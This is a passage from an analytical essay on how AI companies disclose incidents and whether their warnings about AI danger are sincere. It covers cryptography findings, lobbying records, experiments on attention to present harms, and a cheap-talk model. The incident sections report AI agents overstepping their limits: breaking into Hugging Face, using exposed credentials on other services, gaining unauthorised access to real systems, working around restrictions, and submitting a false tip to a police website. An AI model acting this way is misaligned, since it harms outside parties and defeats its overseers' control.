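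On 16 November Anthropic shared its results privately with several cryptographers. It published four papers on 30 November, and an independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel found that the new attack would need "vastly more computation" than older attacks that were already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the standards. But the attack also showed that enlarging the standards in one way would add less security than experts had thought, and the panel expected attacks to improve.

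It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level their systems can support, and make it easy to replace one scheme with another. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

The public therefore got the papers, an independent assessment and instructions all at once, which is about as good as disclosure of a mathematical result can be. The disclosure still caused alarm. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that RSA, a widely used encryption method, had been broken, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, traced how they spread. *Nature* speculated on 26 November about a devastating breakthrough.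 Then a cryptic social media post pointed people to the panel's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. The panel was meant to calm people, but they took its existence as evidence of a catastrophe. A permanent panel that regularly published routine findings would probably frighten people less.

Walsh (2026) was angrier in *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*. He complained that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic made "ominous, vague statements", and that security staff then had to drop other work to answer questions from journalists and customers. That disruption was real, even if nobody intended it. Anthropic made clear in its papers that the attack posed no practical threat, but by then the rumours had already caused the disruption.

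### A weakness the companies kept secret

Walsh's article appeared on 1 December. The next day the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately told it of discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public.

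Officials' descriptions of the danger were hard to reconcile. The NSA warned of a "significant threat" in its own release, but said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Both descriptions could be true of an attack that only a few governments could carry out, but officials left readers to work that out.

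On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up part of the confusion. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it. His agency had learned of it through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. NIST's reassurance that day covered only the new standards and Anthropic's published results, but a hurried reader might have thought it covered everything.

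The companies confirmed their role on 5 December, two days after the *Financial Times* reported it. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both were among eight technology companies that publicly backed the NSA's call on 2 December. People who read that endorsement at the time could not tell that two of the companies behind it had prompted the NSA's warning.

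Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, called the whole process "messy and confusing". The lack of detail had left room for speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Some of the withheld information soon became public when *The New York Times* reported on 7 December that the weakness affected elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, the newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI had reproduced the finding in November.

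If those dates are right, at least a month passed between the discovery and the public warning. Knodel concluded from the lattice episode that responsible communication sometimes "means waiting to communicate". This is good advice for a theoretical attack that requires a machine nobody has. Waiting is much riskier for encryption in daily use because, as the NSA warned, adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Improving the encryption afterward will not protect the data they have already collected.

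The companies defend their research by arguing that American laboratories are not the only ones, so it is better to find weaknesses early and give defenders time. The same argument supports early warnings. If other laboratories may soon find the same weakness, keeping the method secret gains only a little time, and defenders can use that time only if they know there is a weakness to address.

Defenders could act without knowing the method, because replacement standards had existed since 2024. Naming the algorithm would have helped them decide which systems to fix first, but as Kaminsky learned, it would also have shown attackers where to look. Withholding the name was reasonable. The agencies had less reason to leave people guessing whether the warning was about the lattice papers, because they could have answered that on 2 December without helping attackers much.

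The companies' own plans may be the best clue to how serious the weakness is. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline for switching their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's cyber agency, which also knew of the discovery, kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The companies may find it easier to move quickly, but outsiders would learn a lot from an explanation of the difference.

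### When the company's own model causes the incident

When a company's own models cause an incident, the company has less need to keep secrets from attackers, especially after the maintainers have patched the flaws, and more reason to protect its reputation.

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, announced on 16 July that it had stopped an attack by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, it's unclear from this case whether OpenAI would have reported it unprompted.

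OpenAI (2026) called its first account preliminary and said it was publishing early to help defenders understand what had happened. It privately reported a flaw in another company's software to that company, and publicly named the product a week later. The statement's title was less frank, saying that OpenAI and Hugging Face had partnered "to address security incident during model evaluation". Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* called this title "somewhat laughable", since OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. The statement's text did call the incident unprecedented.

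OpenAI revised its account as it learned more. On 28 July it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and explained that the "pre-release model" in its first statement was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A day later it named the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as its outside reviewers. METR and Redwood were to assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their engagement. METR's investigation came out on 26 August, and OpenAI's technical report was public by the following day, when *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) described it.

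Publishing early and correcting the record later served defenders better than a month of silence would have. But OpenAI did not mention in its July statement the ignored safety warnings that *The New York Times* later reported. A company investigating itself can leave out its managers' conduct even when its account of the software is accurate.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he later called for "radical transparency". His company's business depends on people sharing AI models openly, so he has an interest in arguing for openness, but the company's prompt announcement of the breach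 gave him some standing to do so.

Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act "as if OAI-HF had happened to them". His own company, Anthropic, had already found similar incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic said the test environment had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search and reports that Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

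In a September follow-up, Anthropic released one of the transcripts for outsiders to study. The company judged that its models had misbehaved within a narrow scope, had never tried to hide what they did, and were unlikely to act this way in ordinary use. Other researchers can use the transcript to challenge Anthropic's reading of that case, but they can't check whether the search missed other cases.

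On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. These actions were milder than those in the summer's reports, but some took place during the company's everyday internal work. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

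In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did no harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their criticism was reasonable, because a false tip in a murder case can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police are better placed than an AI company to judge whether it did.

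The Hugging Face attack was far more serious, yet the public learned of it much sooner, largely because the victim had a security team that noticed it. The Philadelphia police had no obvious way to tell that a stray tip came from an AI model. Victims like the police depend on the AI company's own monitoring, so a promise to report incidents promptly after discovery does little to help them if discovery takes two months.

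Anthropic still deserves some credit for publishing minor incidents that might never have come to light. If such reports bring only condemnation, companies will be tempted to look less hard for incidents. American aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Some AI laws now require companies to report critical incidents, but a false tip that ends up in a spam folder would probably not count.

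### What a useful disclosure contains

Readers first need to know what happened, including when the event took place, when the company noticed it, when it told those affected and when it told the public. The gaps between these dates show whether the company's monitoring or its management was slow. A company may have a reason to be vague about the date of a cryptographic discovery, since the date could indicate how hard the discovery was, but that reason hardly applies to a false tip.

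A disclosure should also identify who is affected and who is not, because giving everyone the same instructions will either frighten people who are not affected or fail to move those who are. Whitehouse did this well when he told ordinary people not to worry about their bank accounts and said that those with automatic updates would get the better encryption without doing anything. Operators of sensitive networks got a different message, with a list of tasks from the NSA that included finding every vulnerable algorithm and dealing with equipment they could not patch.

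Companies should state separately how sure they are that a danger exists and how sure they are about its severity and timing. "No immediate threat" can mean that an attack is impossible today, that it is too expensive for criminals, or that nobody has tried it yet. The lattice panel was much clearer, because it gave a minimum cost for the attack and said it expected improvements.

Finally, readers need to know who has checked the claim, what they saw and who chose them. Anyone can read the lattice papers and the panel's reasoning, but the public has to rely on Whitehouse's word that the secret weakness is valid. His word is some evidence, because his agency did not discover the weakness and has nothing to sell.

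A company that must keep the details secret for now can publish a hash of its full report, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, but when the company releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged.

The review panel also asked AI companies to share their failed attacks, including which systems they targeted and how much effort they spent on each. Such a list would give attackers little help, and a bank could use it to decide which replacement to buy.

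## Are the warnings marketing, or a way to shape regulation?

Walsh called Anthropic's encryption announcement a publicity stunt, and critics have suspected the same of such warnings since they began. In 2023 Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, dismissed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

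Critics accuse leaders of using their warnings to advertise their products, invite rules that hurt smaller rivals, draw attention away from harms AI already does, and prepare investors for a share sale. They often treat these four charges as one, but each rests on different facts, so a critic may be right about one and wrong about the others.

### Advertising by alarm

A company that warns its product could end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and customers and investors will pay for power. The warning therefore raises demand, which gives leaders who know this a commercial reason to keep giving it. Serazio (2026) made this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Richard Seymour made a similar one in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adding that insiders who talk this way imply that their own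 work deserves unprecedented investment.

Seymour's article draws on "criti-hype", a notion from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. In criti-hype, a critic accepts a company's inflated claim that its invention will transform the world, but finds the prospect terrifying. Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists, who spread the industry's hype while believing they oppose it. A chief executive who warns about his own product is a stranger case, because he makes both the inflated claims and the criticism.

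One test, based on Vinsel's idea, is whether anyone has shown that the technology can do what a warning describes. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview does fairly well on this test because software maintainers could check the bugs the model found. A warning that AI might kill everyone by 2030 does badly on it, though it may have other merits.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks Amodei has exaggerated for years. In November 2026 he reposted a video of Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony and wrote that Amodei had behaved this way since GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019 when Amodei led research there. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) supports him with a test by Cornell researchers, in which the full GPT-2 scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a model half its size that OpenAI had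 already released.

OpenAI therefore gained little safety by holding back the largest version for a few more months. But the scores don't show that OpenAI was only pretending to be afraid. Both were fairly high, as someone worried about convincing fake text would have expected. OpenAI also had no commercial product at the time, though it did need money. It created a for-profit arm the month after it announced GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

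The claim that warnings raise demand is the weakest part of the argument that they are marketing. Investment and alarm have grown together since 2022, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch, argued in September 2026 that investors may now read danger as a sign of technical leadership, even if the warnings are sincere. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the summer's incidents hardly looked like polished publicity. He has a point. The Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's agents were skilled but also that OpenAI couldn't contain them, and a bank choosing a supplier would notice both.

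LeCun rejects the charge that the warnings are marketing. He told Fortune that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He also called Amodei "deluded", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei is cynically promoting a product.

The charge that the warnings are marketing is partly right. When Anthropic or OpenAI describes a dangerous ability in detail, it also advertises that ability, whatever its intent. But nobody has shown that warnings of extinction increase sales.

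### Rules that burden rivals

LeCun's main accusation concerns regulation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Frightened legislators pass stricter rules for AI.
2. A large company can afford to comply with them more easily than a small one, and a company that gives its models away may be unable to comply at all.
3. The leaders of large AI companies know this and exaggerate the danger in order to get such rules.

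In a 2023 post quoted by Futurism, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they govern. He made the same accusation against Anthropic in November 2025, after the company reported a cyberattack carried out almost entirely by AI and a US senator, Chris Murphy, called for tougher regulation in response. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun thought the aim was to shut out open-source competitors. He has since argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI but not research, because rules on research entrench the largest firms (CFA Institute, 2026).

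In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in it. The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and LeCun now runs an AI start-up.

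The claim about start-ups is weak because the laws in question mostly exempt them. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The main duties in SB 53, one of the state laws Sacks had in mind, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks's complaint about having to follow different rules in different states is stronger, but it is an argument for one national law, which Anthropic also wants.

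LeCun's version is stronger. It concerns open-weight models, whose learned numerical settings anyone can download and run. In the testimony LeCun reposted, Amodei told senators that a company that controls its model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. He argued that a company can do none of these things once it releases a powerful model openly. Anthropic could therefore comply with a law that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but an open-weight developer could not.

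The issue became more pressing in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter asking the US government to leave such models unrestricted, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He admitted that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

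Amodei asked instead for tighter limits on chip exports, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors directly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies. That seems right. The proposals would probably help Anthropic's business, but there are also good security reasons for them, so we can't infer Amodei's motives from their commercial effect.

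If Anthropic hoped that fear of AI would bring it friendly regulation, the early results were poor. In June 2026 the Trump administration cracked down on the company while trying to avert a wave of AI hacking. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), thought the crackdown set a precedent against American models doing even defensive security research.

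### What the companies lobbied for

A company's record on legislation is a better test than its motives of whether its warnings are meant to shape regulation. If it is using fear to obtain strict rules, it should support those rules when a legislature proposes them.

The California bill SB 1047 was the first big opportunity for AI companies to support regulation. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and face lawsuits from the state if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The company argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive developers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it.

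Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, including removing most of the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

SB 53, the disclosure law that replaced it, required much less. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI urged California to treat companies as compliant if they already followed certain federal or European arrangements.

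Political spending followed a similar pattern. Leading the Future, a group that prefers a light national framework to state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

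Brockman used his own money, not OpenAI's, to help fund a campaign against a legislator who had passed limits on AI. He later joined Altman in signing the November post, which asked for much stricter limits on how capable AI may become. He may have changed his mind, or he may distinguish between state and federal rules. He has not explained which, and until he does, people who favour regulation have a reason to doubt him.

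This record counts against the charge of regulatory capture through strict rules, at least for OpenAI and Google. Their leaders warned of extinction, and the companies then opposed the strictest bill under consideration. The record supports a different complaint, that they enjoyed a reputation for wanting regulation without accepting much of it. Anthropic comes closer to the pattern Sacks describes because it supported state laws. But large companies could easily comply with those laws, and small companies could mostly ignore them.

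### The leaked bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said it contained proposals Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft lets readers compare what Amodei asked for in public with what his staff proposed to legislators.

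Amodei's June essay had used the Federal Aviation Administration as its template, which can ground a type of aircraft by its own order, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. But under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block an AI model, by showing a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

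*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the company's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Both bills would have outside evaluators assess companies for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators and set standards for them, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. AI companies could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

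The court would decide every question "without deference" to the evaluators or the department. It would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

Both bills would override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so Anthropic was asking Congress to replace a law it had endorsed a year earlier. Its draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the dangers of automated AI research, but he thought it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model.

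Anthropic soon promised changes, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its head of federal affairs conceded that the bill's language on state laws was "not precise enough". Six weeks later, Amodei called in his November essay for government testers or licensed third parties with the power to block both training and release. That would fix two of the faults Hashim found. The next draft Anthropic gives Congress should show whether the company changed its position or the essay was just more ambitious than its lobbying.

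The leak is the best evidence that Anthropic asks for less in private than it does in public. But it counts against the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals, because the draft would mostly protect developers from the government, and it would protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would fail to enforce rules against everyone. That fear was understandable after the June crackdown. Still, rules written to protect the regulated company are also a form of regulatory capture, and on this evidence Anthropic's critics in the safety movement had a stronger case than Sacks did.

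### Attention to present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that "the real danger is not in the future" but in job losses, surveillance and growing concentrations of power today, as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. Many critics go further and claim that warnings about the future make the present worse. They reason that the public and lawmakers have limited attention, and that stories about extinction draw much of it away from harms such as discrimination by automated systems or fake pornography. The journal *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

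In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of this argument that concerns ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short introduction. Others saw five headlines about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

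The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which should have fallen if the critics were right. The rating of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

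One result did point the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.) From that experiment alone, critics could fairly have claimed some support. But the third experiment, which had more participants, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

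These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the few minutes after they read it. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated warnings. They also can't show what happens in a legislature, where a committee with limited hearing time has to choose a subject, even if voters can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

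The European Union is the critics' main example of a distracted government. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, recalls in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that official documents once used "AI risk" to mean proven harms. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

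The order of events gives this account some support, but the Act's contents fit it poorly. The version that became law in 2024 still banned some uses of AI, regulated its use in hiring and policing, and required labels on deepfakes. Negotiators had also added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Fear of future AI therefore seems to have added to the older concerns rather than replaced them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses, arguing mainly that European businesses needed simpler regulation to compete.

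The leaders now also warn about some of the harms on Whittaker's list. Amodei writes about unemployment and the use of AI to seize power, and Altman writes about a few companies controlling the technology. The distraction charge fits the one-sentence statement of 2023, which mentioned no AI risk except extinction, much better than the essays of 2026. The leaders still say little about discrimination or the treatment of the workers who label training data.

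Even if warnings take up some attention, the danger might deserve it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The fact that extinction is speculative does not by itself mean legislators should spend no time on it.

### The comparison with tobacco

Kayser-Bril also compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953 the heads of several American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to respond to evidence that smoking was dangerous. They chose to call for more research, and for decades their industry used doubt to delay regulation. The nuclear industry has likewise played down the risk of accidents. AI executives do the reverse and announce that their products could wipe out civilisation. Kayser-Bril thinks this is a new strategy for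 the same purpose, because a terrifying future makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control what they built.

If companies normally hide dangers because admitting them is expensive, then an AI leader's warning is some evidence that the leader believes it. Tobacco executives knew more about the risks than they told the public, which was central to the scandal. AI leaders, by contrast, have published their fears, and a court could one day treat those statements as evidence that they knew of the danger.

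Neither reading is quite fair, because the tobacco and AI industries were talking about different kinds of harm. Smokers were already dying in 1953, so they or their families could sue, and customers could quit. Human extinction hasn't happened, so nobody can sue over it, and an AI leader risks much less by mentioning it. The closer parallel is how AI companies respond to people who say a product has already hurt them. After the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused his death and said he had misused it. Kayser-Bril notes that Meta and YouTube, accused of designing addictive products, argued in court that the evidence was too weak.

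The comparison therefore shows that an AI company can be frank about hypothetical disasters and as defensive as any other business about actual complaints, but not that it invented the disasters to draw attention away from the complaints. Kayser-Bril offers no evidence of a plan and doubts there was a secret meeting, suggesting that executives more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

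### Warnings before a share sale

The newest charge is that the warnings are marketing ahead of a stock market listing. In early June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had filed preliminary paperwork to go public. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that within the same fortnight both companies released new flagship models and published papers that discussed slowing AI development worldwide. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, told AFP that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address the public backlash against AI.

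The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, made a similar accusation that September. According to Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026), he saw the leaders' fears as a way to talk up the price of companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations.

Marcus and Burry have different theories of how the warnings would help the sale. In Burry's, investors hear that AI is dangerous, conclude that it is powerful, and pay more. In Marcus's, the public is already hostile, and the companies offer restraint to calm it before the hostility hurts the sale. If either theory is right, the timing of the warnings should depend on the timing of the sale.

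A planned stock market listing doesn't explain OpenAI's warnings, because Altman's grew stronger after he had put the listing off. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that by mid-September he was calling a listing "ill-advised" while Anthropic pressed ahead. OpenAI was still seeking private money, so he had investors to impress, but that has been true every year since 2019 and can't explain why he said little about catastrophe in 2024 and a great deal in 2026.

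Anthropic's timing fits the charge somewhat better. Amodei published his September essay about two months before the company's shares began trading. But he published a more demanding one soon after trading began, and in it he announced delays to Anthropic's own work, which were unlikely to please new shareholders. A sudden improvement in AI models could also explain both the listing and the warnings, since it makes a company more valuable and gives its leader more to worry about. The charge could still be true of Anthropic, but there is little evidence for it besides the timing.

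### What motives can settle

Several leaders talked about these dangers well before they had products to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* recalls Altman joking at a 2015 conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, co-wrote a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. They can't have invented these fears to promote ChatGPT or Claude. But they could still have exaggerated them later, and Altman's fear was part of the pitch for founding OpenAI.

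The behaviour of other large technology companies is stronger evidence that the warnings are not a common industry strategy. If warning of extinction reliably brought in money or favourable laws, more executives would do it. Huang and Zuckerberg dismiss such warnings. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Their companies have sold enormous amounts of AI and computing power while sounding optimistic. Perhaps warning of danger only helps a company whose customers already think of it as careful, which would make it a strategy for Anthropic and few others.

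Self-interest and sincerity can also go together. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters, Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers who wanted less competition. One person can have both kinds of motive. Amodei may believe that open release of a powerful model would be a disaster and also know that his company would earn more without it. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive influences him, and he may not know himself.

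The leaders' motives don't matter much to the question of whether AI is dangerous. An engineer who reports a crack in a dam may hope to win the repair contract, but someone still needs to inspect the crack. Listeners can check whether people with less to gain agree. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio has spent his career mostly in universities. Both think the risk of catastrophe is serious. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents, because he thinks OpenAI's agents did what people had asked them to do inside badly designed barriers. Other researchers can test that claim about the agents' behavior by studying the incident records, without settling anyone's motives.

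## When is a company's warning believable, and do its actions match?

Outsiders can't directly observe whether a leader is sincere, so they need another way to decide how much of a warning to believe. Much of what AI company leaders say about future danger is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by saying it and the listener can't check it.

Cheap talk can still be informative. A local who gives a tourist directions to the station sacrifices nothing and offers no proof, but the tourist can usually believe the directions because the local has no reason to mislead. The more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, the less the listener can learn.

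### How much a biased speaker can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies, not its exact value. An MIT OpenCourseWare game theory lecture includes a simple version of their model that is easy to apply to AI.

Suppose the risk from a new AI system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. The public chooses a response on the same scale, such as how strictly to regulate, and wants it to match the risk. It therefore responds with its best estimate, the average of the values it still considers possible. The company wants a response higher than the risk by an amount b. The mathematics is the same whether the company wants rules that burden its rivals or cares more about safety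 than the public does.

If b were 0.1 and the public believed exact figures, a company facing a risk of 0.3 would report 0.4 to get the response it wanted. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would start reporting 0.5, and the public would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the company says only whether the risk is below or above some cut, x. The public responds to "below x" with x/2 and to "above x" with (1 + x)/2, the midpoints of the two ranges. The company has no reason to lie if, when the risk is exactly x, it likes both responses equally. It wants x + b, so that must lie halfway between them:

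x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

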